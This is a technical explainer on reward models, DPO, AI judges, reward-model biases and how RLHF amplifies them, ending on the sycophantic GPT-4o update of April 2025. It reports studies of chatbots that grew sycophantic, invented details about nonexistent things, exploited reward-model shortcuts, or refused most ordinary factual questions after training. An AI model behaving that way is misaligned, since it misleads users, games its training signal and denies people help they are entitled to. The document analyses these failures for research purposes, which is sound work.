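Here π* takes each answer's starting probability and raises or lowers it according to the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy appears only in the KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best possible policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

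r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out this derivation in their survey. The loss for one preference pair becomes

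loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] )

This is the loss for a standard reward model, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. If β is 0.1, predicting a 73% chance that the chosen answer is preferred requires a reward gap of 1, so training has to raise the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This change is less extreme than it seems, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability to begin with.

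A DPO-trained policy still counts as a reward model because it learned from the same pairs with the same loss as a trained scorer, and it can score any answer to any prompt. The unknown β log Z(x) matters little, because ordinary comparisons don't determine the offset between prompts either. Lambert noted in early 2024, in the Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment*, that a DPO-trained policy is less convenient to use than a trained scorer. Computing the reward requires running both the starting model and the trained one on the answer.

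DPO over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two similar methods, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies with a weak KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest models over-optimised less than the smallest.

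In this form of DPO, the policy generates no answers during training, so over-optimisation doesn't directly fit the usual explanation that the policy drifts beyond the kinds of answer the reward model learned from. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss barely constrains the probabilities of answers outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting policy makes the first two equally likely. One labeller prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the new policy also makes those two equally likely. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% achieve this, but so do 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%, even though nobody judged the third answer.

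In ordinary RLHF, a policy that moved toward the third answer would generate it during training. The reward model would score it, perhaps wrongly, and the KL penalty would apply to the change in its probability. DPO has no such step, and Raheja and Pochhi note that its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers often fall as training proceeds, so other answers must be gaining probability. Rafailov and colleagues report that some of this fall appears necessary for improvement, but that quality declines past a certain point. They also found little or no relation between how accurately DPO's implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the policy's summaries were.

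### Cost, fineness and bias

A scalar reward model needs relatively little compute because it reads an answer once and outputs one number. A judge needs more because it has to write its assessment a token at a time, and it may be a very large model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from Nvidia, uses a judge with 235 billion parameters that discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. Comparing answers in pairs adds to the compute, since 16 answers to one prompt need 16 scores from a scalar model but make 120 pairs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) avoids most of these comparisons by comparing every answer with one fixed reference. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents, describes computing rewards with AI judges as a primary bottleneck. DPO avoids this computation during training, though somebody still has to pay for the preference pairs.

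Scalar scores are also finer than a judge's ratings. In the Interconnects post, Lambert argued that graded rewards were a large advantage for reinforcement learning, though he expected judges to eventually become just as good or better. Fine differences matter because many current algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a judge gives every answer 7 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from that group. *AgentOmnia* uses even coarser rewards, reducing each one to 0 or 1.

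But a fine scale isn't necessarily accurate. When Lambert gave an open reward model fragments of a sentence, "I love to" scored 2.174 and "I love to walk" scored −0.385. That difference is hard to defend, although fragments are an unfair test because reward models learn from finished answers.

AI judges have their own biases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that AI feedback inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic habits, which the policy can learn to exploit. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, so Liu and colleagues shuffle them before each assessment. A judge may favour answers from its own model family, perhaps because they resemble what it would have written. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their three regrading models from different companies to reduce the influence of any one judge's bias. Training a scalar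 model or a DPO policy on human choices avoids an AI judge's biases, but the model picks up the labellers' habits.

### What developers reported using in 2026

AI judges and rubrics were common by 2026, at least among developers who publish their methods. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training.

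DeepSeek has moved furthest from the traditional design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses scalar reward models. Programs check the tasks that are easy to verify, and the policy itself judges the rest using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek reports that this makes scoring very robust and needs few human annotations. This arrangement also seems the most likely to make a model favour its own outputs, and DeepSeek's description of the judge doesn't mention a test for that.

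For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained a separate judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, to assess answers against written principles. This let the company steer the chatbot on subjects such as safety and its own identity. The judge supplied rewards alongside many verifiable tasks, and again in a final stage devoted to human preferences. An earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), justifies using such judges by citing several studies as showing that they generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking.

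The evidence that AI judges are better than scalar reward models is more mixed than Nvidia's summary suggests. One of the studies it relies on may well be right about general chat, but when Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model on data comparable to their judge's, the scalar model was better at recognising correct answers to verifiable questions and worse on some other tests. Some developers use both. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rules, trained outcome reward models and AI judges. The two designs also overlap, since the judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* learned from preference pairs with a loss much like the one for scalar models.

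DPO is still used as one component among several. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) includes it in a combined loss at an early stage, before several rounds of reinforcement learning. The labels record whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, which makes them closer to a verifiable reward than to the human preferences DPO was designed for.

The reports give much less detail about the people behind the labels. DeepSeek mentions "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but reports neither their number nor a measured comparison with the scalar models it dropped. Nvidia names two public datasets and adds "some more recently collected human preference data", without saying how much or who supplied it. All these developers release model weights, so their choices are weak evidence about what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use for their closed models.

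## What reward models learn besides the quality of an answer

Before training a chatbot on a reward model, developers can test the reward model by comparing its scores for two answers that differ in only one respect, such as length. Researchers have run tests like this on many open reward models and found that the scores depend on a lot besides quality.

Reward models are likely to learn things besides quality because training favours accurate predictions of labellers' choices, whatever the predictions rest on. Suppose, for illustration, that the longer of two answers wins 60% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish the answers by quality can still reduce its loss by scoring the longer one higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It will then score longer answers too highly when the extra words add nothing. Labellers may choose longer answers because they like length itself, or because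 longer answers usually contain more useful material. In the second case, the labellers chose well and the reward model learned a shortcut.

### Length and layout

Preferred answers in preference datasets are disproportionately long, a finding that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). The labels therefore favor length, but they may not fully explain reward models' length biases. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that these biases generally appear even after developers balance the data.

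In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on school maths problems, where padding a correct solution doesn't make it wrong. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one just as often when the correct one is padded. The table shows the results, along with those of two other tests, one with hedged answers and one with users who are wrong.

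| Reward model | Prefers correct solution to wrong one | Same, with correct solution padded | Accuracy lost when a correct answer is hedged | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
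| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The old DeBERTa model did no better than chance at picking the correct solution unless that solution was also much longer. The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Penalising padding is reasonable, and the language model that padded the solutions could have introduced some mistakes. But AllenAI's model, which usually picked the correct solution, hardly did better than chance once that solution was padded.

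The size of the bias also depends on how researchers measure it. Across the RewardBench 2 test set, the scores of all five models still rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61, though some of that could reflect differences between prompts. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value. This figure matters more for training, which compares answers to the same prompt. Length seems to be a fairly small problem for these models in ordinary chat, though it can be a large one in deliberately padded maths answers.

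Layout includes headings, lists, bold type and paragraph breaks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures one part of it by counting line breaks. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test built from votes on Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The test uses pairs in which the voter preferred one answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. If a reward model scores the longer answer higher, that voter's taste can't explain the score. Some of the votes must be flukes or personal quirks, though, so even a perfect model of average preferences would get some pairs wrong.

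### Confident wording and openings

To test for a bias against hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. The hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. This also shows how much the first few words of an answer can matter. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert uses "prefix bias" for cases where the beginning of an answer has a disproportionate effect on which answer is preferred.

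Some preference for plain wording makes sense, because a correct answer is more useful without a hedge. But the models also tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated without one. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 2.4% of the time. AllenAI's model was an exception on one of the four question sets, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

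Fein and colleagues then looked for this bias inside the models. They took the lists of numbers from which a model computes its scores, averaged them for hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave them a direction, p, that represents hedging. For any answer with list h, they could then remove that direction:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

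If w is the list of weights in the scoring layer, the score changes from w · h to w · h − (p · h)(w · p). In effect, the correction removes the model's penalty for hedging.

This almost eliminated the penalty in every model. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred plainly worded answers almost every time on MMLU, both on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly (99.7%) and on those where it hadn't (98.6%). Afterwards the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. So the model had some information about its own reliability, which a blanket preference for confident wording had hidden. That preference looks like a shortcut, but the experiment can't show whether the model learned it because labellers like confidence or because the better answers in its training data rarely hedged.

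### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that preference models often favoured answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. Fein and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, using only questions that each model initially got right. When they added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored that answer higher than the correct one between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time.

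DeBERTa's rate, the highest, is slightly misleading because the model agreed with users about as often when they were right (60.2%) as when they were wrong. The extra sentence may simply have disrupted its scoring. AllenAI's model is a clearer case of sycophancy, agreeing 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58.3% when the user was wrong. The test used short factual answers, so it doesn't measure flattery.

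When a reward model doesn't know the answer, the user's suggestion is useful evidence, so agreeing with the user isn't always a fault. This may be why removing a single direction worked for hedging but not for agreement with the user. On maths questions that AllenAI's model had got wrong by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion 96.3% of the time before the direction was removed and 27.6% afterwards. After the removal, it also sided more often with users who were wrong.

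Lambert attributes sycophancy to the labellers, and notes that the criteria they work from often don't cover it. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with suggesting that the person who writes a prompt perhaps shouldn't also judge the answers. People who have just stated an opinion are not the best judges of a reply that disputes it. But some of the bias may come from the language model that the reward model is built from. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study in which fine-tuning five language models on warmer conversations, without any preference training, made them affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more. A reward model built from one of these could have the same tendency before it is trained on any comparisons.

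### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

All of these tests start with a guess about what the bias might be. Another approach is to score many texts and look for anything strange. Lambert did this on a small scale in the Interconnects post, using fragments of the sentence "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?" The fragment "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. Adding the comma lowered the score to 1.619, and adding "what" lowered it to −0.201. The fragment ending at "what do you" scored highest, at 2.377, while the full sentence scored 1.298.

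These numbers seem arbitrary, but a model trained on finished answers hasn't learned how to score a sentence that stops at "what". Lambert notes that rewards for incomplete answers vary wildly, and that developers therefore commonly give these answers much less weight in reinforcement learning.

Christian and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for one-word answers. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as a reply. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma have 256,000. Many tokens are pieces of words or computer code, but testing all of them finds the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token replies without anyone having to guess them first.

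Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and a high score to "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama model gave its highest score to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

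Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minorities. The Llama model ranked "homosexuals" second from last. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. If so, the labellers may have rightly rejected hateful text, and the reward model learned to give low scores to words for the people that text was about.

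The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website whose visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29, which means a reward model and the visitors agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first.

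The models and the website's visitors disagree about where the universe should rank, but this is not a serious failing. The visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they were asked only "Which do you rank higher?" These differences don't as easily explain why the visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked the same item 6,591st on average.

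Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the prompt did not simply reverse the rankings. Some noncommittal replies, such as "depends", scored well on both prompts. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for common words being more positive, common words still scored clearly higher in only two of the ten models for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

There are too many possible longer answers to test them all, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For "What is the best thing ever?", the best result they report for the small Gemma model ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A chatbot is unlikely to write that unprompted, but the reward model would not discourage it.

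### Values inherited from the base model

The two models from one developer had learned from the same preference data, so that data can't explain the difference between "love" and "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the base models.

One study tested ten leading open reward models on 54 variations of a prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It measured values using a psychologists' dictionary of words about agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends"). On prompts asking for the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts asking for the worst thing.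 The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43), meaning the two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

Both the Gemma and Llama models had more communion words (such as "love") than agency words (such as "freedom") among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was wider for Gemma. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. The Llama models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts, so the other four are harder to interpret as values.

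Christian and colleagues then tested the language models that the reward models were built on. They measured the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each agency and communion noun as a reply. The same pattern appeared in both models' chat versions and in the versions trained only to predict text, so the preference existed before any reward training.

They also compared the two language models directly, by calculating DPO's implicit reward as though someone had trained Llama from Gemma. The difficulty is that the ratio of the two models' probabilities can be enormous for junk that neither would ever produce. To deal with this, the researchers multiplied by the average of the two probabilities:

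score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability Gemma gives a word and q is the probability Llama gives it. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 60%. Its score is 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a hundred million, the code is 10,000 times more probable in Llama, but its score is practically zero.

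By this measure, "Freedom" was the reply that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. "Love" was at the other end, behind only a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of chat models, using Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

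More preference data reduces the inherited difference. The researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference, and the source of the data mattered little.

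That amount is not always enough, however. Reward models built on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs did not bring them into line with either of the others. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too. By comparison, HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the largest recent public sets of human comparisons, has only about 40,000 pairs.

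It is less clear how much these biases matter for full-length answers. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words, but they didn't train a chatbot to check. A bias toward the word "freedom" probably makes no difference to an answer about Python. It could matter for the career prompt, where one answer might recommend going freelance and another talking to colleagues.

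Reward models also respond to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. They may come from the preference data, since the language models in the study wrote many of the answers in popular datasets.

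### Evidence that the score also tracks quality

In the maths test, the four newer models chose a correct solution over a wrong one of similar length 75–85% of the time, so they had learned something about correctness. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for other qualities with a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on the list of numbers from which the model computes its score. The classifier had to predict annotators' ratings of an answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the classifier can predict the ratings for a quality, the reward model must have encoded information about that quality.

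On the easier version, the best reward model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline using the same Llama model. Most of the improvement was in harmlessness, which rose from 80.4% to 90.9%. Helpfulness rose by 4.8 points and correctness by 3.2. The high scores for complexity are less informative than they look. Five of the reward models got exactly 90.9%, probably because their classifiers gave the more common label every time. No reward model ranked near the top on all six qualities.

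Huo and colleagues also trained chatbots with ten reward models of their own. For each quality, the reward models that did better on MRMBench produced better chatbots, with correlations above 0.8. This is good evidence that the encoded information matters in training. But the ten reward models differed only in their base model and amount of preference data. More data may have improved everything at once, so the correlations don't show that each quality has a separate effect.

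Surface features can also contain information about what people want. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Using the text alone, all ten scored below 0.74 ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when the models also received four measurements: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, but together they were informative. A reward model that ignored length and tone completely would therefore probably be worse at predicting people's choices.

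### Whose choices are in the data

MRMBench measures quality by annotators' ratings, so a high score shows that a reward model agrees with another group of annotators. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular chatbots. Companies usually buy this data from specialist vendors, with whom they agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT. The data arrives in weekly batches, and developers expect to discard more of the first few, which are used for calibration. The data therefore reflects the buyer's idea of a good answer, as paid workers understood it, more than the workers' own preferences.

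Labellers' working conditions may also explain some of the surface biases. Unlike a customer asking for advice about their own career, a labeller comparing two answers has no personal stake in which is better. The labeller has only the text and a set of instructions to go on, with more pairs waiting. When labellers can't check the facts, they are probably tempted to judge answers by their length and confidence instead.

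The form that labellers fill in also affects the data. Anthropic's early form used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labellers couldn't choose a tie, while Arena allows ties. Lambert notes that researchers have studied such details very little. Christian and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that asking only which answer is better, never which is worse, could leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. They didn't collect labels both ways to test this.

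Ordinary users also supply some choices, for example when they pick between two answers in ChatGPT. Companies may train on these choices or use them only to evaluate their models. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a bias came from the labellers, their instructions or the training.

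## How training on the score changes a chatbot's behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so a bias in the reward model can become a bias in the chatbot's answers. One formula combines the three factors that determine how strong this bias gets: how often the chatbot already gave such answers, how much higher they score, and how heavily the developers penalize moving away from the starting policy.

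### The best policy for a given score

The algebra behind DPO already gave the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β):

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a shorter derivation that makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the policy gives slightly more probability to one answer. Per unit of added probability, the objective changes by

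r(y) − β log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] − β

At the optimum, this value must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from a lower-value answer to a higher-value one would improve the objective. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula above.

The table applies the formula to three invented answers to the career prompt.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 |
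|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain text, opens by praising the user | 1.0 | 70% | 53% | 1% |
| B: uses headers, no praise | 1.5 | 28% | 35% | 3% |
| C: uses headers, opens with praise, cites made-up statistics | 3.0 | 2% | 11% | 96% |

With β = 1, the policy still usually gives answer A. With β = 0.25, it gives answer C almost every time, although C was very rare before training.

The change is so abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the score difference divided by β. Before training, the odds of C against A are 1 to 35. C scores 2 points higher, so training multiplies those odds by e^(2/β), which is about 7.4 for β = 1 and about 3,000 for β = 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person would prefer C to A are also about 7.4 to 1. So training with β = 1 multiplies the policy's odds by the predicted odds of human preference, and training with β = 0.25 multiplies them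 by the fourth power of those predicted odds.

Suppose the reward model overrates C because it can't check the statistics, and C deserves the same score as A. Before training, the average deserved score is 1.14. With β = 1 it rises slightly to 1.18, because B has also become more common. With β = 0.25 it falls to 1.02, while the reward model's average score rises from 1.18 before training to 2.93. A rare answer can become the most common one if the reward model overrates it and the penalty is weak.

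Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward model's scores is known. Noisier labels shrink the gaps between scores, so training at the same β changes the chatbot less. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimum. It therefore does no harm here that human comparisons leave the offsets between prompts undetermined.

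With no penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, so someone who asked for career ideas twice would get the same five ideas. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. They cite earlier work on translation, summaries and stories in which training on a reward made the text less fluent and less varied.

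Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the score as evidence. On this reading, the penalty helps define the target and is more than a safety measure added to reinforcement learning. They also distinguish choosing a bad target from failing to reach it. The formula describes only the target, and real training runs stop well short of it.

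### Why a feature becomes more common

Developers rarely care about the probability of one particular answer. They want to know whether the chatbot will use more headers, write longer answers or flatter people more. For small changes, the formula implies a simple rule:

change in the average of f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

Here f is any feature of an answer expressed as a number, such as its length or whether it has headers (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). The covariance is calculated over the starting policy's answers to one prompt, as the average of f × r minus the average of f times the average of r. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. Differences between prompts don't count, because the policy doesn't affect what people ask.

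For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals

p (1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it)

where p is the share of answers that have it. In the table, 30% of the answers have headers before training. They score 1.6 on average and the others score 1.0, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.126. With β = 1, the rule predicts an increase of about 13 percentage points, and the exact formula gives 17. With β = 4, a much gentler push, the two figures are 3.2 and 3.3 points.

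Because of the factor p(1 − p), training can select a feature only if it already varies. If the starting policy always uses headers, or never does, rewarding headers changes nothing at first.

The rule also doesn't depend on why answers with a feature score higher. The reward model might give higher scores for headers themselves, or for something else that answers with headers tend to have, such as more detail. Headers become more common in both cases.

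Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version for any strength of training. The change equals the covariance between the feature and e^(r/β), divided by the average of e^(r/β). The exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few answers can reverse the direction of the change. For example, answers in the table that open with praise score lower on average (1.06 compared with 1.5), so gentle training (β = 1) reduces their share from 72% to 65%. Stronger training (β = 0.25) raises it to 97%, because one high-scoring answer that happens to open with praise then makes up most of the output.

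Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n sampling to a chatbot that had only been through SFT. As n grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the rule predicts.

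A version of the chatbot trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. This fits the theory, but the theory doesn't establish how much of the difference came from the reward model. The agreeing and correcting answers were written to instructions, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for the answers a chatbot would give without them.

### Forecasting 54 training runs

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the covariance rule more directly by editing reward models and predicting the effects. The study started from six versions of a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters, each already trained for 600 steps on the score of a small reward model. These chatbots' answers contained, on average, about 16 headers or bold phrases and about as many list markers.

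The researchers retrained the reward model nine times on the same pairs of answers, changing only the labels. For eight versions, they shifted the labels to change the scores for different combinations of headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. The ninth was a placebo that kept the original preferences. They trained each of the six chatbots on each of the nine reward models, in 54 runs of 200 steps each.

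Before any of these runs, the researchers sampled 16 answers from every chatbot to each of 200 prompts and scored the answers with all the reward models. They calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score that an edit caused. This fixed the forecasts, so nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

With two of the eight edited reward models, answers grew out of control, with 48% and 30% of them reaching the length limit. A rule set beforehand excluded those two models from the main analysis. There were 24 forecasts for the other six, one for each combination of edit and the four edited features. Twenty of the forecasts pointed in the same direction for all six chatbots, and all 20 were right at the end of training. The covariances also explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

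The 82% figure depends on one number per feature that the researchers chose after the runs to convert covariances into amounts of change, so the covariances predicted only the relative size of the changes. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the same conversion numbers and replacing the original reward model with three better ones, two from the same family trained on more data and one from a different family. The forecasts got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change. Formatting and length still increased under all three better reward models.

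Wang and colleagues also made forecasts from the test described in the previous section, in which researchers delete one feature from an answer and measure how far the score falls. These forecasts got the same 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the change. Nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where they explained 7% of the change, compared with 84% for the forecasts from covariances. When a reward model gives extra points for headers, answers with headers become more common, and those answers also tend to be long. Deleting the headers from an answer shows how much they add to its score, but not which other features will become more common along with them.

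In the same experiment, after 200 steps with β = 0.005, the features had moved only about a fifth to a quarter as far as the rule predicts for a fully trained policy. In longer runs, formatting initially changed at about the same speed for all three values of β, so the learning rate and the number of steps matter more than β early in training. The penalty mattered later, but less than theory predicts. Cutting β to a quarter should have made the final change about four times as large, but it didn't quite double it.

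These results come from one small chatbot and cover only features that a program can count. Wang and colleagues got similar results with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides each reward by the spread of scores for the same prompt. Forecasts for a larger chatbot, or for a trait such as condescension, would need separate tests.

### Formatting and fabrication

An experiment on two small chatbots shows that training can change the content of answers as well as their layout. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used one chatbot built on Qwen and one on Llama. In separate runs, they trained each chatbot against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model. The two reward models had learned from the same pool of preference data and were about equally accurate.

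The researchers then asked the chatbots about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbots invented details 83% and 95% of the time. Training on the Qwen reward model's score raised the rates to 97–100%, while training on the Llama reward model's score lowered them to 17% and 30%. But the two chatbots trained on the Llama score also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

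Neither reward model reliably distinguished true claims from false ones. On the original chatbots' answers, the Qwen reward model scored invented details well above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model tended to give higher scores to signs of diligence, such as advice on where to look. Training hardly changed the chatbots' agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and neither reward model scored such agreement much higher. The covariance rule predicts this, because training should not increase a feature that makes no difference to the score.

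The same researchers studied formatting in three model series, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of these models, so outsiders can compare a chatbot before and after each training stage. The researchers gave each version 1,000 prompts and used a program to detect formatting such as headers and lists. The share of answers with formatting rose from SFT to DPO by 24 percentage points in Tülu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in OLMo 3. The share then stayed flat during the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

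Many of OLMo 3's answers reached the length limit, which could have distorted the count. Raising the limit changed the increases by less than one percentage point.

The covariance rule should apply to DPO's implicit reward in roughly the same way. The lack of change in the final stage also makes sense, because a program that checks maths answers gives no extra reward for headers. But it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the final stage trained on problems with checkable answers, while the test used general chat prompts, where there may have been less reason for anything to change. The three series also come from one developer with similar recipes, so they aren't three independent cases. Some of the extra formatting may be an improvement that readers want.

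### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward changing a released chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

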